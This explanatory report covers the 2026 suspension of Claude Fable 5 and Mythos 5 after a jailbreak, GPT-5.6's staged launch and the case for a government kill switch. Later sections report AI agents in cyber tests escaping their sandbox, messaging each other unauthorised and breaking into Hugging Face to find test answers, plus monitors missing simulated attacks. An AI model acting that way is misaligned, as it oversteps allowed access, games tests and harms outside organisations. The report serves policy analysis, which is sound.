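# Stable Access to Frontier AI Models Under Security Controls: Suspensions, Export Controls and Compliance Layers

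## Why access to an AI model can be cut off or restricted

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, run most of them on servers and sell access over the internet, so customers depend on software they don't hold. During 2026 these companies and the US government began to restrict who may use the strongest models and for what, because the models can find software flaws, help with dangerous biology and operate computer systems. In the most drastic case, a US order led Anthropic to switch off two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all users worldwide on 12 June 2026. The government fully lifted the order 18 days later. People who build work around such a model are concerned with access stability, which is how far they can rely on the model to remain available,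 on the same terms and with the same behaviour, and on being told about changes in advance.

### Hosted models and downloaded weights

A trained model consists mainly of its weights. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein describes them in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) as billions of numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. Under hosted access, the weights stay on servers owned by the provider or a cloud company. The user types into an app or has a program send a request through an API, a channel by which one program calls another. The server checks the account, runs the model on the request and sends back the answer.

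Users therefore depend on the host for every answer. The host can withdraw a model by refusing requests for it, and has no copies to recover. Anthropic received the June order at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and, as Rozenshtein recounts, withdrew both models within hours. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud also lost access. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists all three among the places where the company still had to restore the model.

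*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a developer that hosts its model can still do after release: monitor use, limit its rate, detect anomalies, revoke a user's access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer can do none of this to a copy of the weights that someone has downloaded. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users, but a determined person can find a copy that someone else has stored or reposted. A developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are released, an asymmetry that *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, treats as a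 defining feature of open-weight models.

This permanence has benefits and drawbacks for the user. Someone who holds the weights has a model that no outsider can withdraw or alter, and can keep sensitive data on the premises. But they have to install any repair themselves, whereas a host can repair a flaw for all its users at once. The largest open-weight models also take substantial computing power and expertise to run, as Tse and colleagues point out, so many organisations would have to rent them from a hosting company. These organisations could still move the same model to another host. Choosing an open-weight model usually means giving up some capability, though perhaps not much, since *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best proprietary ones.

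### The capabilities behind the restrictions

A security-sensitive capability is one that a provider or government treats as a security risk in the wrong hands. Three recur in the 2026 restrictions.

One reason to restrict access to an AI model is that it may be able to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a programme to secure important software with a model named Claude Mythos Preview, describes a flaw the model found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw had been there for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. The system's maintainers have since repaired it.

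Another concern is that a model could assist dangerous biology. Designers of gene therapies that use adeno-associated viruses to deliver genes need to know which genetic changes still let the virus's outer shell assemble. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 predicted this better than specialised protein models, although the company had not trained it for the task. The same skill could help somebody design a harmful virus. The result indicates where capabilities are heading more than it demonstrates a fully developed danger, since Anthropic describes shell assembly as the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting.

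The remaining capability is running code to act on computer systems. A model with access to a machine can issue a command, read the result and choose the next command, for hours or days. The payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 took a day to make a change across 50 million lines of code that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. A model can work through the stages of a break-in in the same way, from scouting a network to moving between machines. Anthropic designed its safeguards to cover those stages as well as the writing of attack code.

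These abilities are useful to honest and malicious users alike. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". The program's owner might ask this to repair it, and an intruder might ask it to break in; both would want the same list. Biology has the same difficulty. Makers of live vaccines must grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains. The uses differ mostly in what the person does afterwards, which the request may not reveal. A provider can scrutinize the request or the person sending it, but it will make mistakes either way, because a capable attacker can phrase a request innocently and an honest researcher may lack the credentials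 to prove good intent.

Three terms come up wherever providers screen requests:

- A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. It makes errors in both directions, and a provider that sets it cautiously blocks more harmless requests in order to miss fewer dangerous ones.
- A fallback model is the less capable model that answers when a classifier blocks the requested one or a suspension removes it. When Fable 5 came out, requests that set off its classifiers for cybersecurity, biology or chemistry went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.
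- A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Some jailbreaks unlock a single narrow behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful ones.

AI providers have begun to restrict who can use their strongest models. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019, but offered its successor GPT-3 only through an API and a web interface. *Structured access* (2022) argues for this kind of hosting because it lets the developer monitor use and block people who break the rules. For some years afterwards, nearly anyone with an account could use the best hosted models, while other developers, including Meta and DeepSeek, continued to publish weights. In February 2026, OpenAI began to tie its more permissive cybersecurity help to identity checks. In April, Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. According to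 Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), roughly 50 organisations received the model, and on 2 June the company extended the programme to about 150 more. OpenAI planned wider access in April, for thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of verified security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

### Suspension and the export rules

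Suspension is the withdrawal of a model already in use, by government order or by the provider's decision. In June 2026, the US government used export control law, which developed around physical goods and technical know-how.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs export controls on civilian goods and technology with military uses. An export licence is BIS's permission for a particular export. *530 Commodities and Technical Data*, part of the US Postal Service's rules for mailers, states that exporters of certain goods, software and technology must obtain a licence before sending them out of the country. Most exports don't need a licence. Whether one is required depends on the item, its destination, the recipient and the intended use.

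BIS usually changes these requirements by publishing a rule, but it can act faster by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires that company to get a licence for a stated export. Several parts of the regulations grant this power. Under one of them, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, BIS can notify a company individually when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will serve the military intelligence of China, Russia or certain other countries. BIS then reviews licence applications with a presumption of denial, so a licence requirement under this provision comes close to a ban.

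Such letters can cover items that needed no licence the day before. BIS sent some to chip companies in 2022, ahead of its October rule on exports to China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023). The lawyer in that report complained that the items do not appear on the export control list, which leaves other firms without a public rule to consult. More often, a letter concerns particular foreign customers. CM Trade Law's *BIS Issues Best Practices Guidance for Mitigating Export Diversion Risk* (2024) describes letters that require recipients to resolve warning signs about an identified foreign buyer or request a licence before exporting to it. The June 2026 order was far broader. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it covered any foreign national, inside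 or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees.

The rule on deemed exports is a precedent for applying export controls inside the country. When a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. An AI company can therefore make an export by sharing controlled technology with its own foreign researchers in the United States. Whether a customer's use of a hosted model counts as an export is a separate, disputed question.

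### Staged release, trusted access and compliance layers

A provider or government can also limit access without taking a model away from its existing users. In a staged release, the provider offers a model to selected users first and to more users later. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it at first offered the model only to customers approved by the Trump administration, at the administration's request (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, Associated Press). OpenAI called the arrangement temporary and said it should not become the default.

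Trusted access gives vetted users a model with fewer restrictions than the public version, and the arrangement can last indefinitely. For example, Anthropic released one underlying model as both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The public received Fable 5 with all its safeguards, while a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers received Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* shows that the company kept this division for the next pair. In October 2026, Anthropic sorted its verified security users into three tiers of access.

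A compliance layer is a condition or check between a user and a model, such as an identity check, a filter, a data-retention rule or a government review. Several can apply to the same request. When Fable 5 launched, for example, classifiers screened each request, and businesses also had to let Anthropic keep all their traffic for 30 days, even if they bought the model through another company's cloud. The retention rule is a routine contract term for most customers, but it makes the model effectively unavailable to a business whose own obligations forbid outside storage of its data.

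### The four parts of access stability

These interventions harm users in different ways, so it helps to divide access stability into four parts. Availability is whether the model answers at all. Eligibility is whether a particular user is allowed to use it. Unchanged behaviour means that the same request, under the same model name and terms, gets the same kind of answer as before. Notice is whether the user learns of a change, preferably in time to prepare.

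| | Availability | Eligibility | Unchanged behaviour | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Ends, sometimes for everyone | May be the order's stated target | A fallback model answers, or nothing does | May be a few hours or none |
| Staged or trusted access | Continues for those admitted | Main effect: someone selects the users | Vetted users meet fewer blocks than the public | Rules may be public while the date of wider release is not |
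| Compliance layer | Model stays on | Identity or data rules can exclude some users | Main effect: some requests get a block or a weaker answer | Ranges from a message on screen to silence |

In practice the columns overlap. The June order was an eligibility rule that barred foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone, including Americans. If the company had been able to sort its customers by nationality, most US users would have kept their access under the same order.

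A model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, it had a new classifier that flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. On 7 August Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier, and in its own tests the number of biology requests sent to the fallback model fell by about 85%. By then the fallback had also changed from Opus 4.8 to the newer Opus 5. A clinic that tried the model in June and again in August would have found the service noticeably different, and in this case better.

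Anthropic warned users about one restriction on Fable 5 but initially chose not to alert them when another applied. On launch day it told subscribers that the model would leave their standard plans on 23 June, which gave them two weeks to arrange an alternative. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that, according to the model's technical documentation, Fable 5 would also give deliberately weakened answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development without alerting the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers protested, it apologised and agreed to make the restriction visible. The objection did not depend on how much traffic was affected, because users who don't know an answer has been weakened have no reason to try another model, as they could if they saw a block.

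## How the US government restricted three model launches in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. That day, members of Project Glasswing who already had Mythos Preview could upgrade to Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement, reported that the safeguards passed a request to the fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, in under 5% of Fable 5 sessions.

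Anthropic did not expect the safeguards to hold against everyone. In a bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding faults, testers worked for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, but the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic wrote at launch that it probably could not rule out such jailbreaks, and that it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to catch. So when somebody got past the safeguards within days, people mostly argued about how much it mattered.

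Anthropic had told the US government about the Fable 5 launch several times and met no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Security agencies were still uneasy about Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that the administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before the launch. If the Post is right, the events of the following days gave officials an occasion to impose controls that some of them already wanted.

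### Amazon's report and two accounts of its importance

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells Anthropic's models through its cloud. In the days after the launch, Amazon researchers found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards with prompts, and the company told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak but also said that he worried about the cyber capabilities of every frontier model, according to people familiar with Amazon who spoke to Herrera and Nolan. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

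Anthropic agrees that the bypass worked. The technique got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said the flaws it had seen were minor, previously known, and could be found by other public models. It later explained that it sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the line still hasn't reached anything dangerous. Anthropic calls this band a safety margin and says the Amazon technique got no further than that. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read the report when Anthropic shared it with her and told Axios that the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking what ordinary defenders would ask.

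The government's reasons are known mostly from unnamed officials, because the Commerce Department's order gave none. The officials said the bypass opened up dangerous capabilities. One told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats, because none exceeded Mythos's level. A source familiar with the government's thinking also blamed Anthropic's attitude, saying the government would not have stepped in if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

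Anthropic seems to have focused on what the researchers had got out of the model, which was modest, while officials seem to have focused on the capabilities the safeguards were meant to block. A small gap in the safeguards is more alarming if one thinks a patient attacker could widen it. A US official later said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) that the government had run its own tests, but the article gives no results. Anthropic named the models it had used for comparison, so its claim is easier to examine.

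### How much warning Anthropic had

Anthropic and the government also disagree about the hours before the order. According to an Anthropic source cited by Axios, officials called at 1 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without giving details. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had never before indicated that it considered the export of Fable 5 such a threat.

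Officials describe a longer effort. Understanding AI's *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic* quotes a Politico report of a "frantic 24-hour effort" to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Digital Today, also drawing on Politico, reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came to the phone about 75 minutes after officials first tried to reach him, and that three calls followed. Both versions may be partly true, since officials could have spent Friday morning urging a withdrawal without the company understanding that refusing would lead to an order.

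*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Spencer Fane, treats the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to comply with the written order. Placing the deadline before the letter fits the evidence better, because Herrera and Nolan also place it there and Fable 5 kept answering for more than four hours after the letter arrived.

### Why an order about foreigners shut out everyone

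Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm. It required the company, until further notice, to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere, access to either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times (2026). In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress described the order as an "is informed" letter with a worldwide licence requirement.

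Anthropic already kept its strongest models from foreign adversaries, as Axios noted. Blocking more countries would not have satisfied this order, because it also covered foreign nationals in the United States, such as a French engineer using Fable 5 in an Ohio office. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time. Business customers made this harder because many of them pass on requests from their own users, whom Anthropic never deals with. The order took effect immediately, leaving no time to build a checking system.

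Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising that the letter meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick said this was the goal, according to the US official in Axios. That matches the government's demand earlier that day to fix the jailbreak or remove the models. A nationality check would have met the letter's terms, but if the official's account is accurate, it would not have achieved the government's goal.

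### The evening of 12 June

Anthropic first told customers about the suspension on the Claude status page at 8:50 pm, about three and a half hours after the letter came, according to the copy in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). Software developer Simon Willison reported on his blog that Fable 5 still worked at 9:01 pm (Willison, 2026). He then ran a script that sent the model a greeting through the API about once a minute. The model replied at 9:57 pm, but the next attempt, at 9:59, returned an error message with advice to use Opus 4.8.

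The same decision cut off Amazon's cloud customers, because Anthropic had asked Amazon to revoke access to both models for all users in all regions. Amazon announced this in a notice posted at 9:26 pm, which is preserved in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, the same day. All other Anthropic models, including Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, remained available.

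Running Fable 5 sessions ended in errors, and enterprise customers lost access at the same moment as free users, according to The State of AI, a news site. Claude Marketplaces reported that new sessions opened with the user's default model or Opus 4.8, while API requests that specified Fable 5 returned an error. People chatting with Claude could therefore continue with a weaker model, but programs that used Fable 5 stopped working unless their developers had named a substitute.

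Products built on Claude differed in the same way. Notion, which makes workplace software, disabled Fable 5 and moved its customers' automated agents to Opus 4.8, announcing the switch at 11:04 pm (Pingoru, *Notion incident*, 2026). At Netlify, a web-hosting company that passes requests on to AI models, calls to Fable 5 failed. Netlify posted its first notice at 4:25 the next morning (Pingoru, *Netlify incident*, 2026). Users of both products depended on a decision by a company they may have had no contract with.

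Ordinary model retirements happen much more slowly. AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, the model's page in Amazon's cloud documentation, gives an end-of-life date no earlier than 9 June 2027 and a legacy period of at least six months. A customer who planned around those dates had good reason to think the model would last a year, but it was suspended after four days.

### Talks and a partial return

Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief compute officer, spoke with Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, several times over the weekend. Senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that they would meet the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June, and that further meetings were planned at the CIA and with the White House science adviser. Sources in the article blamed haste and clashing personalities for the government's choice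 of such a blunt measure.

The first round of talks had ended in an impasse by Tuesday. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials were insisting on safeguards nobody could bypass. Many security specialists think no AI company can build such safeguards, so this demand, taken literally, would have kept Fable 5 offline indefinitely, but the eventual settlement required less.

According to the US official in Axios, Anthropic came to Washington hoping to show it had already solved the problem. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, found its changes inadequate and told the company to make more. The agency heads then gave their approval one by one.

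Mythos 5 returned first. In a letter dated 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, as reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He kept the right to change the list "at any time". The list covered more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). About 200 firms had access to Mythos earlier in the month, according to Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026).

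The government first released Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, because it could identify that model's users and assess each organisation. Hundreds of millions of people had been able to use Fable 5, so its safety depended on classifiers that officials were still testing. A hospital or small software firm outside the approved list had to wait for Fable 5, the model designed for general use, while selected companies worked with the stronger Mythos 5.

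### The conditions for lifting the order

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models in a third letter, dated 30 June. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 in its own apps and API on 1 July, and Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirmed the same day that the model was also working on Amazon's cloud.

The main technical change was the new safety classifier, which Anthropic trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. When it doesn't, the company expects the answer to lack the detail an attacker would need. The classifier also increased false alarms during everyday coding.

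Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This seems to conflict with the official's account that CAISI had rejected the first fixes. The statements could both be true if the agency thought the safeguards were strong overall but wanted this particular weakness fixed properly.

Anthropic made four commitments to the government in its announcement:

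- It will give government partners early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. Officials can test both before a broad release, with Anthropic staff working alongside them.
- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse and notify the government. It will share the new safeguards for independent testing and provide its threat reports before publication.
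- It will set up dedicated teams for joint security research and supply a significant amount of computing power for government testing.
- It will work with officials and competitors towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for all frontier developers.

Lutnick's letter lists three commitments, according to Spencer Fane: to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols and standards for present and future releases, and to inform it of malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. The two lists only partly overlap. Joint research and computing power, for instance, are only on Anthropic's, and it is unclear whether falling short on them would count as a breach. As Spencer Fane points out, the letter sets no criteria for reimposing the controls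 and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal, so customers were no better protected against a sudden withdrawal on 1 July than on 9 June.

None of the announced conditions concerned nationality. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users globally, including the foreign nationals whom the order had barred. Axios reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* that it was still unclear, when the controls ended, what the company had done about access by foreign nationals. This is consistent with the view that officials wanted the model offline until they were satisfied with its safeguards, and used an export rule because it was the quickest way to do that.

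The return was incomplete for some customers. Anthropic had promised subscribers Fable 5 at no extra cost for fourteen days, but the suspension took up ten of them. To replace the lost days, subscribers got a week, to 7 July, when they could use up to half of their weekly usage allowance on the model. Foreign members of Project Glasswing waited longer for Mythos 5. The licence requirement had been lifted, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which domestic and international partners could have the model.

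Sources give different lengths for the episode because they count between different events. Spencer Fane and Axios use 18 days, the time from the order of 12 June to its withdrawal on 30 June. It was 19 calendar days from the evening the models went offline to the return of Fable 5 on 1 July. Pingoru's *Is Anthropic down?*, which draws on Anthropic's status page, lists a 19-day incident beginning on 13 June, because the notice was posted on that date in Universal Time. Notion's incident lasted 18 days and 19 hours, or about 19 days. Axios also called the episode a "20-day showdown", which fits if both 12 June and 1 July are counted.

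### The delayed launch of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to approved customers at first. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*). OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before the Anthropic order, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to Lutnick about it on 24 June.

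The limited preview began on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partially returned. It covered three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a mid-priced model; and Luna, the cheapest. Partners could use them through the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but ChatGPT users could not. According to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), OpenAI proposed customers' names and the government gave feedback on them.

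OpenAI's own tests help explain the government's interest. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws while producing about a third as much text. In the web browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that the model was below the critical level for cybersecurity in its own safety policy. The company agreed to the restricted start as the fastest way to a wide release, but complained that such a process keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders.

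CAISI tested the models during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. A source confirmed on Tuesday 7 July that the administration had approved the launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, published the next day. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that all three models would launch publicly on Thursday 9 July.

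A White House official disputed that the government had any approval to give. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, citing the president's executive order of 2 June and adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. This may be legally correct, since OpenAI described its restricted launch as a response to a request. But it complied two weeks after the same administration had forced a competitor's product off the market. A person familiar with the Anthropic order had already told Axios that it was "a de-facto licensing regime" and predicted that companies would not defy the White House afterwards.

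Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that some observers saw the order against Anthropic as punishment. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought limits on military uses of its technology. OpenAI's Altman was on better terms with the administration and had sat beside Trump at the G7 summit in June, yet officials asked OpenAI to hold back too. This suggests they were worried about models of this strength, whoever made them. Hostility may still have made Anthropic's treatment harsher. Officials made a request to OpenAI before its launch but gave Anthropic an order with penalties after its models were out, and either the timing or Anthropic's history with the administration could explain the difference.

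### A recall and a delay from the user's side

People who could not get GPT-5.6 on 26 June still had the tools they were already using, but people who had been using Fable 5 could end up worse off than if they had never tried it. The technology publisher O'Reilly described one writer who had Fable 5 build a set of tools for him. Even before the shutdown, Fable 5 refused one task and handed the session to Opus. Opus was good at most things, but it could not operate those tools, so for him it did not replace Fable 5.

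A delay is also easier to plan around. OpenAI's customers knew from the first day that the company hoped to release the models widely within weeks, and it took 13 days. Fable 5 users had no date. Herrera and Nolan reported that an Anthropic executive in Seoul said on 18 June that he was very confident the models would be back "in the coming days". They came back 13 days later. A team that believed him and waited would have lost almost two weeks, while one that rebuilt its work around another model would not have needed the replacement for long.

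Unlike a full recall, a delayed launch favours some users over others. Everyone lost Fable 5 on the same evening, but the companies on OpenAI's list had 13 days with a stronger model than their rivals could buy. Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan warned that an informal system without published criteria or an appeal process leaves excluded companies with no recourse. The list for Mythos 5 had the same effect between 26 June and the return of Fable 5. Excluded companies may also find the loss hard to notice, because they get no error message when a model has not yet reached them.

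Users would probably prefer a delayed launch to a recall, but a delay does not rule out a later recall. According to Anthropic, the US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release, as part of a programme that ran to thousands of hours. The model was still recalled three days after launch, because Amazon's researchers found something that had not led anyone to stop the launch during the earlier testing.

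## The case for government power to stop access at once

Supporters of the June suspension think a government must be able to take a dangerous model offline immediately, without first writing a rule or holding a hearing. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would create a shutdown power. Officials in June feared that people would misuse a model, while the bill deals mostly with models that act against their developers' wishes.

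### The argument for acting first

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, set out the administration's case on X the day after the order. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that they then imposed the export control "reluctantly". He argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition. Rozenshtein quotes him as writing that Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". An official also told Politico that export controls were "a last resort", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

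Lutnick named only a general danger in his letter. He wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July, saying it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). BIS had not consulted other departments through the process it uses for licence applications, and Kessler said the law did not require it to. He also doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security". But he expected public standards for the whole industry and described the restrictions as a step towards them, according to *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift,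 2026).

Officials and the bill's sponsors made their points separately. Put together, they form an argument with four premises:

1. A dangerous model can do harm faster than an agency can write a rule.
2. The provider earns money while the model stays online, so it should not be the only one to decide whether to stop.
3. The government knows about classified threats that the provider cannot see.
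4. A government can reverse a mistaken suspension, but nobody can reverse a major attack.

If all four are true, the government should be able to suspend a model first and settle the details afterwards. The sponsors of the Kill Switch Act drew their main evidence from a series of incidents that became public that July.

### AI agents that broke out of tests

For a test of how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, OpenAI reduced their usual safeguards and placed them in a computing environment that was supposed to have no open internet access. Agents running on the models found a way out, shared discoveries with one another and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company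 never planned to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

Hugging Face contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI identified itself five days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had broken into three outside organisations, the first in April, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). These models did not have to escape, because the company and its testing contractor, Irregular, had misunderstood each other and left an internet connection open. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no connection. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed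 to reach had not noticed the break-ins. In August, Meta disclosed a similar incident in a test that Irregular ran, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

These incidents changed the argument because no person had asked for the attacks on those companies. If a user asks a model for help with a break-in, the provider can refuse or close the account. An agent that runs code keeps going without new requests, so somebody has to stop the running program. Lieu described this as a move "from AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

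The incidents are a good argument for being able to stop a model quickly, but a weaker one for giving the government that power, because the companies did stop their tests once they understood what was happening. OpenAI failed to recognise the problem soon enough, and an official with the power to shut down the model would have known even less than the company did. In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents exchanging unauthorised messages and reaching the internet, but the company did not begin stopping the test runs until 19 July, more than a week after the agents had got to Hugging Face.

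OpenAI has since told staff to pause the relevant activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But in a set of 40 simulated attacks, Anthropic's monitors missed half in all ten trials, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

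### How well the premises hold

The July incidents support the premise that harm can spread faster than an agency can write rules. OpenAI's agents went from finding exposed passwords to controlling several groups of Hugging Face's servers in about two days. In one of Anthropic's tests, a malicious software package was public for roughly an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. But Congress or an agency can decide beforehand who may order a shutdown and on what grounds, so the need for speed does not justify acting without criteria. Speed also matters less for a jailbreak, which does harm only when someone uses it, and only to the extent that it gives them something other tools don't.

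The evidence about profit is mixed. Anthropic kept Fable 5 online after officials asked it to stop, but a company that thought the bypass was minor would have done the same. AI companies sometimes interrupt expensive work. OpenAI paused part of the training of its next models after the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found signs of a problem. Neither company had to take a product away from paying customers, though, so these examples are weak evidence of what a provider would do in that position. The conflict of interest is a good reason for an outside check, but it doesn't show that the outsider's judgement of a particular jailbreak is correct.

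Secret information is harder to assess. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Intelligence agencies might well know about such a group before the company does. According to Tom's Hardware, an Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak. Private companies uncovered both the jailbreak, which came from Amazon, and the July break-ins. The government therefore probably has more of an advantage in knowing who is trying to misuse a model than in knowing what the model can do. Secrecy also prevents a provider from fixing a problem that officials won't describe.

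The June order was reversible in that users got the models back. Lutnick withdrew it after 18 days, citing a new evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. But users could not recover the lost time, and a two-week delay in repairing a security flaw could allow an attack.

The importance of this asymmetry depends on how much a suspension lowers the chance of an attack. A suspension is worthwhile if that reduction, multiplied by the damage the attack would do, exceeds the cost of the suspension. If an attack would do $1 billion of damage and a suspension would cost users $50 million, the suspension must lower the chance of the attack by more than five percentage points. If attackers can get the same help from another model, the reduction may be so close to zero that the suspension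 would not be worthwhile even against a much more damaging attack.

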